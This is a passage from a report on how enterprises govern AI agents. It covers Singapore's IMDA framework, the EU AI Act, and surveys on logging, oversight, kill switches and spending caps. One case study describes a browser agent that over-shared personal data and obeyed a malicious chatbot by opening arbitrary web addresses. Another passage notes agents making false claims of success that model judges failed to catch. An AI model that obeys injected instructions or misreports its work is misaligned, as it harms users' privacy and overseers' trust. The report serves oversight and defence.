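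IMDA published version 1.5 on 20 May, after feedback from more than 60 companies. The January version already recommended a unique identity for each agent, but the central catalogue is new. The May version also suggests measuring how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions, and how long they take. It treats a low rejection rate as a possible sign of rubber-stamping. Like Claude Code's high approval rates, a low rejection rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless, and planted requests are a better test.

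### What the case studies add

The May version also added more than ten case studies. The most useful is from GovTech, the agency that builds Singapore's digital government services. It introduced two coding agents in October 2025, at first only for its own employees, on low-risk systems and without access to MCP servers. During this phase it built central logging and tested a way to connect to approved servers from an isolated environment. Developers at other agencies will get access next, followed by contractors. GovTech reports that its first setup for MCP was too cumbersome. It also found that constant requests for approval tired users, so it now lets agents run some commands in a sandbox without asking.

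Another case study reports failures that Google and Singapore's government found when they tested agents that operate a web browser. In one test, an agent filled in applications for social assistance and often included personal details that weren't needed. The testers read its recorded reasoning and found that it sometimes assumed it had to use all the information it had received. In a separate test, the agent talked to a malicious chatbot and sometimes opened arbitrary web addresses because the chatbot told it to.

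Some of the case studies in IMDA's framework fit poorly with its advice, so they aren't all models of how to apply it. IMDA recommends giving agents the least access they need, but Stability Solutions gives its 26 internal agents as much information as possible so that they can coordinate across teams. IMDA also recommends authorisations that last for a limited time or a single session, but Tencent's coding agent makes approval of a shell command permanent for that project or command. Both companies may have good reasons for these choices.

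The companies involved also have an interest in looking good. Dayos' press release *Singapore IMDA Defines What Qualifies as Agentic AI* (2026) describes the framework as a public "procurement checklist" and presents the company's own product as meeting it. Dayos says its agent replaced a ticketing system in 45 days and saves $121,000 a year in licences, but the case study doesn't give the agent's error rate. Rajah & Tann's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI Updated with Case Studies* encourages businesses to compare their own practices with the examples, and discloses that one of the firm's partners contributed to the update. The case studies are good evidence that these designs are feasible, but they don't show that the designs prevent incidents.

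### When the EU AI Act covers an agent

The EU AI Act is binding law, but it has no separate category for agents. Its main operational duties apply to high-risk systems, and an agent's purpose determines whether it is high-risk. High-risk systems are either safety components of regulated products, such as machinery, or systems with uses listed in the Act's Annex III. According to FEDIL, Luxembourg's business federation, those uses include employment screening, credit scoring and education.

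The refund agent is probably not high-risk in this legal sense, even though the company's register puts it in the top class. If the company also let it decide which customers may pay in instalments, the agent would be assessing people's creditworthiness and could well become high-risk. A general office agent can also change category if someone in human resources asks it to rank job applicants. The Act distinguishes providers, which develop a system or put their name on it, from deployers, which use it. A deployer that turns an ordinary system into a high-risk one by changing its purpose takes on the provider's heavier duties. A company could become a provider without its legal department noticing, which is a good reason to record and review each agent's purpose.

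The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The amendment took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Leaseurope's *New application dates high-risk AI system rules* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products.

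From then on, the following duties will matter most for agent operations:

| Duty | Control that would help satisfy it | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The system can record events automatically throughout its lifetime (Article 12) | Traces of every run, and audit records of important actions | Which events, and whether to include prompts |
| Providers and deployers keep the logs they control for at least six months (Articles 19 and 26) | Retention rules for traces | When six months is too short |
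| People can oversee, override and stop the system (Article 14) | Approval gates and a kill switch | Whether anyone must approve individual actions |
| Deployers assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it (Article 26) | A named owner and trained reviewers | How many agents one person may oversee |
| Deployers monitor the system, and suspend it and inform the provider if it poses a serious risk (Article 26) | Monitoring and an incident procedure | How often to check |

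Keeping only a random 1 per cent of traces would be hard to reconcile with the logging duties. Article 14 calls for a way to stop the system in a "safe state", so a kill switch that interrupts payments halfway may not be enough. If a vendor hosts the agent, the deployer may not control the logs and should make sure its contract gives it access to them.

A transitional rule exempts most systems in use before the start date until their design changes significantly, which makes version records legally important. For an agent that gets a new model every few months, it is unclear which update would end the exemption.

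Some duties already apply. The transparency rules generally took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. They require that customers can tell they are dealing with an AI system unless this is obvious, so the refund system needs a notice at the start of each conversation. The amended Act also requires companies to support their staff's understanding of AI. Training owners and reviewers would help meet that duty, though the Act doesn't specify how much training is enough.

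### Guidance from other agencies

Singapore's Cyber Security Agency has drafted separate guidance on securing agents. IMDA refers companies to it for taint tracing, a method of mapping how untrusted data can move through a system. In the refund system, the customer's complaint is untrusted, and the map would show its route through the policy agent to the tool agent that pays. A policy check before the payment would cover that route, but the company has to decide which other routes need a check.

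In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started an initiative on agent standards in February 2026. Its cybersecurity centre also asked for comments on a concept paper about identifying and authorising agents. Separate agent identities and narrow, short-lived credentials are the obvious controls, but a concept paper doesn't impose requirements. Inside Global Tech's *Agentic AI* reports that France's data protection authority, the CNIL, has published a note on agents and data protection. Data protection matters especially for traces, because a company that records every prompt to satisfy one rule may keep more personal data than another rule allows.

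### Does a register control anything?

The main objection to registers and committees is that they record controls without enforcing them. A register can list a $500 limit while the gateway allows $5,000. A committee can approve an agent one week and never learn that a new release changed it the next. If the committee meets for two hours a month and has 40 new agents to consider, each gets three minutes. Code Partners makes the related argument that human sign-off would wipe out the financial benefit of having a thousand agents perform small tasks every minute.

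A register that is only a spreadsheet doesn't prevent an emergency, though responders can use it to find out whom to call. In the PocketOS case, a register might have recorded that the access token was for managing web domains. Somebody would still have had to notice that the token worked for the whole account.

A register can control agents once other systems depend on it. If the sign-in system issues access tokens only to agents with a current entry and an owner, an agent loses access when its entry expires, without a committee having to meet. Staff also have a reason to register their agents, because agents need an entry to get access. The committee can leave low-risk agents to standard rules and spend its time on high-risk agents and exceptions. However, a fault in the register can stop healthy agents, and the check doesn't cover agents that use an employee's login or an old key.

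A company can test its agent register in an afternoon by picking ten entries at random. For each entry, it contacts the owner, compares the recorded permissions with the real ones, and has the agent try an action in a sandbox that its rules should block. The company can also count how many agents its reviews restricted or retired in the past year. If none of 200 agents were, the reviews are probably a formality.

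## What enterprises have and have not built

Nobody seems to have inspected the controls of a large sample of companies, although a company can test its own register in an afternoon. The evidence on what enterprises have built therefore comes almost entirely from interviews and surveys, and most of the surveys have a sponsor with something to sell.

### Agents in production in 2025

The strongest evidence is in *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026), a study led from the University of California, Berkeley, and presented at the machine-learning conference ICML. From April to November 2025, the researchers interviewed 20 teams whose agents already served real users, 14 of them in full production and 6 in pilots. They also collected 306 survey responses and based their main results on the 86 that described systems in production or pilots. Every survey question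 was optional, so the best-known findings have smaller and different bases:

| Finding | Base | Range if the sample were random |
|---|---|---|
| 68% take at most ten steps before a person intervenes | 60 surveyed systems | 56–79% |
| 74% rely on human evaluation | 31 surveyed systems | 57–86% |
| 75% work without a formal benchmark | 20 interviewed teams | 53–89% |

Pan and colleagues recruited their samples through their own contacts, Berkeley events and an online course rather than at random, and most of the teams they interviewed were in the Americas. They wanted to document leading practice, and they warn against treating the results as "fixed prevalence estimates".

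The figure on steps shows when a person gets involved, not whether software would stop the agent at step eleven. Some interviewed teams deliberately limited the number of steps, but 16 of the 20 used workflows whose order a programmer had set in advance, and those may simply be short. The figure may also be out of date. The interviewed teams named models such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4.1, which are more than a year old, and the coding runs in *TRAJDEBUG* averaged about 120 steps.

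According to the paper's abstract, 74 per cent of systems depend "primarily" on human evaluation, but respondents could choose several methods. Just over half used a language model as a judge, and 42 per cent used fixed rules. The answers show that most teams have people check the agent's work, but not that people do most of the checking.

Five of the 20 interviewed teams had built a benchmark, meaning a set of tasks with expected answers, much like a regression suite. They usually built it from old logs, test cases or support tickets. The other 15 relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, which give two versions to different users and compare the results. This is partly because good test sets take a lot of work to build. In regulated fields, some teams spent months collecting and labelling data, and a team may not notice an AI insurance agent's mistakes until a patient's approval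 is late.

The interviews are more useful than the percentages because they show how teams manage with few of the controls. One agent that investigates outages has read-only access, so it writes a bug report and an engineer makes the change. Other teams check an agent's changes in a sandbox first, or give the agent a restricted interface to the production system. Every interviewed team that used a model as a judge also used human review, and some sent experts the low-confidence answers plus a random sample of the high-confidence ones.

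A missing control is not always a gap. An agent that can't change anything doesn't need compensating actions, and one that stops for a person after five steps has less need for a loop detector.

### Old models that stay in service

Some teams keep old models running because upgrades break their agents. Prompts, tests and surrounding code come to depend on one model's behaviour, as Nubank found when it switched to GPT-5. Pan and colleagues cite only one interviewed team for this, but a later survey suggests the problem is widespread.

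*Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports on an October survey by the technology news site VentureBeat. Forty-seven per cent of respondents said their company had replaced the model in a live system within the past year and kept the rest of the application. In 70 per cent of those cases, the change took at least a few weeks of extra engineering, and in 36 per cent it took more than a month. Only 13 per cent described it as close to a configuration change. A gateway that switches models with one line of code therefore saves only a small part of the work.

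### What companies can see

Splunk, which sells monitoring software, surveyed 2,050 people in IT operations and engineering for its *State of Observability 2026* (2026). Of these, 85 per cent said it was important to see when a model invents an answer, but 58 per cent said they could reliably catch it (Pogorelec, 2026, *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations*).

Even 58 per cent seems too high a share to be able to catch invented answers reliably. The five models that Advani tried as judges did little better than guessing at detecting false claims of success. In the same Splunk survey, 56 per cent said they couldn't measure the quality of their agents' output. If both figures cover the same people, at least 14 per cent can reliably catch invented answers but can't measure quality, which is hard to imagine. The quality figure concerns agents that diagnose faults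 in IT systems, so it is only indirect evidence about agents that issue refunds.

Estimates of how many companies keep complete records vary widely. Monte Carlo, which sells monitoring for data and AI, found that 47 per cent of 260 respondents had end-to-end traceability. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* that 49 per cent of organisations can audit every action their agents take. A Salt Security survey, described in Radar Digital's *Only 17.5% can stop AI agents, survey says*, found that only 12.5 per cent fully track what their agents do. The surveys may have reached different kinds of companies, or people with different ideas of what complete records are. The wording probably doesn't explain the fourfold difference, because "audit every action" and "fully track" are about equally strict.

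Deloitte asked about governance more broadly for its 2026 *State of AI in the Enterprise* report. About 80 per cent of the organisations lacked mature governance for agents. Deloitte's examples of such governance are clear limits on what agents may decide, real-time monitoring and audit trails. Because the figure combines several controls, it doesn't show which ones a company lacks. A company with excellent audit trails but no real-time monitoring might well count as immature. The category also covers everything from no controls at all to nearly finished ones.

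### How much agents may do alone

VentureBeat ran five surveys in June 2026 and summarised them in *Where enterprise AI agent governance hasn't caught up*. The surveys covered orchestration (101 respondents), evaluation (157), security and identity (107), computing infrastructure (107) and the business data that agents use (101). Respondents were self-selected, and all worked at organisations with at least 100 employees.

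Two thirds of the organisations in the evaluation survey either let an agent change a production system after automated tests alone or were working towards allowing it. According to VentureBeat, 34 per cent already allowed it, and only for low-risk agents. Half of the organisations had released an agent that passed its tests and then failed a customer, and only 5 per cent fully trusted their automated tests.

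Such figures have been unstable in later surveys. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports that the combined share among companies with autonomous agents was 75 per cent in July and 56 per cent in August. Among all 140 respondents in August, it was 47 per cent. The fall might reflect growing caution, since it also appeared among people with the final say on purchases. However, each survey had a separate group of volunteers, and company policies rarely change that much in a month.

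Survey results differ more on what counts as an agent. In June, 71 per cent of respondents said that at most a quarter of their "agents" could complete multi-step work on their own. In a survey of 107 enterprises that VentureBeat published in August, only about 38 per cent put their share of truly multi-step systems that low. Hardly any company could have rebuilt its systems in that time, so most of the difference must come from how the questions were worded or who answered them.

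Zorz also reports that 70 per cent of organisations let agents act without human sign-off. This and the frequent human involvement that Pan and colleagues found can both be true, because a company can let one agent reset passwords alone and still have people approve everything else. Asking companies which actions need approval would be more useful than asking whether any agent can act without it.

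In the June results, 74 of 107 companies let at least some agents share credentials, and only 22 gave every agent its own. Of the companies with shared credentials, 64 per cent reported a security incident or near miss, compared with 41 per cent of those with separate credentials for every agent. VentureBeat concludes that separate identities are the remedy, but the difference could be due to chance because the second group had only 22 companies. Companies with many agents may also be more likely both to share credentials and to have incidents.

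### What companies can stop

The closest figures on cost ceilings come from the survey that VentureBeat published in August. Plumb (2026), in *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending*, reports how the 107 enterprises controlled what their agents spend:

| Method | Share | Can it stop a run? |
|---|---|---|
| Budget caps or throttling in the agent platform | 30% | A cap can; throttling only slows it |
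| A gateway the company built to intercept runaway agents | 25% | Yes, for calls that pass through it |
| Sending heavy work to cheaper models | About 25% | No |
| Reading logs afterwards | 21% | No |

The headline counts only the last group. But a cheaper model does not stop an agent from looping, so companies that rely on cheaper models also lack a ceiling unless they have another control. The shares add to about 100 per cent, which suggests each company gave one main method. If so, up to 46 per cent may be unable to stop a runaway agent's spending. Company size made little difference, as 18 per cent of the largest enterprises and 23 per cent of the others relied on logs alone.

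Fewer companies can stop an agent for other reasons. In Salt Security's survey, 17.5 per cent could interrupt agents automatically. *AI agent governance has an off switch problem* (Zorz, 2026) reports that stopping them by hand is also awkward. In the NewCore survey it covers, most companies couldn't withdraw an agent's access in one step, partly because agents used borrowed identities or had no owner.

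### Three quarters have withdrawn an agent

Companies do withdraw agents, however slowly. Sinch, which sells messaging and voice services to businesses, surveyed 2,527 senior managers at companies with at least 1,000 employees in January 2026. They all helped run their company's use of AI in customer communications. Sinch's *Production is where the real story starts* (2026) gives the question: whether the company had ever rolled back or shut down a deployed agent because of a governance failure. About 74 per cent said yes:

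- 31 per cent because of leaked personal or customer data;
- 22 per cent because of invented answers or a risk to the brand;
- 16 per cent because they couldn't audit the agent;
- 4 per cent for another governance reason.

Rounding explains the missing percentage point. Sinch applies the 74 per cent to companies that had already deployed an agent, but its press release of 13 May applies it to enterprises in general. The sample included companies that were only planning to deploy an agent, according to Sinch's *About “The AI Production Paradox” research* (2026). Sinch's *The AI Production Paradox* (2026) reports that 62 per cent had agents in production. If only that group answered the question about withdrawing an agent, the companies that had withdrawn one make up about 46 per cent of the whole sample.

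Lack of auditability accounts for about 22 per cent of the rollbacks. Sinch gives the figure as 16 per cent, but that is a share of all the answers, not just of the rollbacks. Sinch also writes that companies can't fully diagnose these rollbacks because there is no audit trail. Some of those companies may have understood the fault and withdrawn the agent because it couldn't produce records that a regulator or customer wanted.

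The most discussed result is that the rollback rate rises to 81 per cent among companies that call their guardrails fully mature. Sinch attributes this to better monitoring, which lets these companies notice failures that others miss. That is plausible, since a company can't withdraw an agent over a fault it never discovers. More technical leaders than business leaders reported rollbacks (77 per cent compared with 69), so some people evidently don't hear about all of them.

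Wider deployment could produce the same pattern without any difference in monitoring. If each agent independently has a 24 per cent chance of being withdrawn at some point, a company with five agents has a 75 per cent chance of withdrawing at least one, and a company with six has an 81 per cent chance. One additional agent would be enough to explain the whole gap. Sinch's results for financial services make this explanation more likely, because companies there with more mature guardrails were also further along in deploying agents.

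The agents themselves may also be worse, or do riskier work. A company that trusts its guardrails might let an agent handle customer accounts, where a mistake exposes personal data, while a more cautious company limits its agent to answering questions about opening hours. Or the rollback may have come first. Sinch asked whether a company had ever withdrawn an agent, but asked only about the current maturity of its guardrails, so some companies may have improved their guardrails after a public failure.

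Sinch has published two conflicting readings of the result. In *The AI Production Paradox*, its chief product officer argues that if governance were the remedy, mature teams would roll back less. *The rollback rate is the wrong metric* treats the same 81 per cent as proof that governance works, because the companies noticed the failure and acted. The rollback rate alone can't show which reading is right, because that would also require knowing how many agents each company had and what share of conversations went wrong, as judged by the same reviewers everywhere.

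### Who benefits from a gap

Most survey sponsors sell what their surveys find companies lack. Splunk and Monte Carlo sell monitoring, Salt Security sells security software, and Deloitte sells advice. This affects which questions they ask and which answers they put in the headline, though it doesn't make their figures false. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *87% say their AI controls need to work better* that 87 per cent of 3,600 decision-makers saw a gap in approval and control. Few managers would claim that their controls need no improvement, so a high figure was almost certain.

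Sinch's interest as sponsor is clearest in the recommendations. It reports that satisfaction with communications infrastructure, which it sells, predicts success with AI better than anything else it measured. Its evidence is that satisfaction had a correlation of 0.52 with companies' confidence in their deployments, the strongest among 4,656 pairs of variables. But Sinch also reports that confident companies had just as many rollbacks as others, so the correlation doesn't show that satisfied companies had fewer failures.

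VentureBeat sells no monitoring tools, but it presented its June reports at its own conference and benefits from striking headlines. Pan and colleagues received gifts from 13 companies, mostly in technology, and had co-authors at two of them, IBM and the bank Intesa Sanpaolo. Their paper doesn't promote any one company's product, which is a good reason to give it more weight despite its small sample.

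Respondents have an interest too, and may overrate their control over the systems they run, especially if they have never tested it. In Sinch's survey, 90 per cent were confident that their organisation was ready for agents that talk to customers on their own. The sponsors' choice of questions may exaggerate the gaps, while respondents' optimism may hide some of them, so the published figures could be too high or too low.

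### Adoption by control

The table sorts the controls by the share of companies that appear to have them. "Common" means at least two thirds of respondents, "partial" means between a quarter and two thirds, and "rare" means a quarter or fewer. The samples vary so much that a difference of a few percentage points means nothing.

| Control | Adoption | Best available figure |
|---|---|---|
| People checking agents' work | Common | 74% of 31 deployed systems (Pan and colleagues) |
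| Withdrawing an agent by hand | Common | 74% of companies with deployed agents have done it (Sinch) |
| A decision on who monitors agents | Partial | 38% say they haven't decided (Pogorelec) |
| Caps or gateways that limit spending | Partial | 55% of 107 enterprises (Plumb) |
| A complete record of actions | Rare to partial | 12.5% (Radar Digital) to 49% (Zorz) |
| A set of test tasks with expected answers | Rare | 5 of 20 teams (Pan and colleagues) |
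| Quality checks on live work | Rare | About a quarter of 157 enterprises (VentureBeat) |
| A separate identity for every agent | Rare | 22 of 107 companies (VentureBeat) |
| Automatic interruption | Rare | 17.5% (Radar Digital) |
| Run budgets, step caps and loop detection | Unmeasured | None |
| Staged releases | Unmeasured | None |
| Idempotency keys and compensating actions | Unmeasured | None |
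| Rehearsed shutdowns | Unmeasured | None |
| Complete agent registers | Unmeasured | None |

The common controls rely on people to read the agent's output and switch the agent off when something goes wrong. Automatic controls are rarer. Relying on people can work for an agent that drafts reports for an expert, but a refund agent that handles 10,000 cases a day can pay many customers wrongly before anyone reads the first case.

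There seem to be no published figures on how many enterprises have run budgets, loop detection or rehearsed shutdowns. The 55 per cent with caps or gateways is the nearest substitute for run budgets, but a cap may cover a whole account for a month, and the figure doesn't show how many would stop a single run. Limits on employee spending are better documented, but they aren't run budgets. Automatic interruption could include loop detectors, but also rules that block a forbidden tool. Hou and colleagues counted loops without effective limits in the code of agent projects, but their count doesn't show how many enterprises guard against this fault.

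Many of the companies in Sinch's survey have shut down an agent outside a drill, but the survey doesn't show how long that took or whether a scheduled job later restarted the agent, so figures on drills are still needed. Researchers would do better to ask for facts that companies can look up, namely when they last stopped an agent in a drill, how many minutes passed before its last outside action, and which limit last ended a run. A company that has never held a drill can still call its guardrails mature, but it can't give the date of one.

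### Why the gaps exist

The most common explanation is that companies adopt agents faster than they can build controls. Fierce Network's *AI governance gap widens as enterprises race to deploy agentic AI* covers an IBM survey in which 77 per cent of 2,000 technology leaders said adoption was outpacing governance. Respondents expected an average of 1,661 agents per company by 2027. These are the opinions of people under pressure to adopt AI, and IBM sells governance software, but the findings fit the other evidence.

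Speed can't be the whole explanation, though. Reviewing the 200 agents in the earlier example took 390 hours a year. At the same rate, 1,661 agents would take about 3,200 hours, the work of roughly two full-time employees, which a company that size can afford. Finding the agents and getting somebody to take responsibility for each one is harder.

Unclear ownership is therefore a more convincing explanation for some gaps. In Splunk's survey, 38 per cent of respondents said their organisation hadn't decided who was responsible for monitoring agents. Pogorelec gives the example of an agent stuck in a loop, calling an internal API thousands of times a minute. Engineers see a performance problem, the security team sees a possible attack, and each may wait for the other to act. A circuit breaker would stop the calls whichever team was right, but somebody has to install and pay for it. NewCore's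 finding that missing owners make it harder to withdraw access also supports this explanation. None of the published results compare companies that have assigned an owner with those that haven't, so the size of the effect is unknown.

Immature standards and tools mainly explain the gaps in tracing and evaluation. OpenTelemetry's names for agent operations could still change, and about half of Splunk's respondents said their monitoring tools weren't built to watch AI. Most companies also need controls that work across several products. Plumb reports that 85 per cent of the enterprises in the August survey used at least two orchestration tools, so a budget set in one may not count what an agent spends through another. But a company doesn't need a new standard to give each agent its own account or limit how many steps it can take. Companies that lack these controls probably haven't made them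 a priority. When Pan and colleagues asked developers about their priorities, 38 per cent put technical performance first and only 3 per cent governance.

Enterprises may have lacked cost ceilings simply because model costs seemed small. Teams interviewed by Pan and colleagues in 2025 said these costs were negligible compared with the cost of the experts whose work the agents sped up. That was a sensible reason not to build a budget for each run when an agent took a few steps, but it is much weaker for agents that take hundreds, as Uber discovered in 2026.

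Finally, many products can monitor agents but can't stop them. Dynatrace's *The pulse of agentic AI in 2026* (2026), based on a survey of 919 leaders, calls observability a "control plane". Dynatrace sells observability software, and the label blurs the difference between monitoring and control. A dashboard can show that an agent is overspending, but somebody still has to stop it. The logged warning in the refund system had the same weakness.

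However, slightly more of Salt Security's respondents could interrupt agents automatically than could fully track them, which doesn't fit the idea that companies have simply built monitoring before enforcement. Companies may also have a good reason to monitor without enforcing when most of a detector's alarms are false. That reason doesn't apply to fixed limits on spending or refund size, which a program can check exactly.
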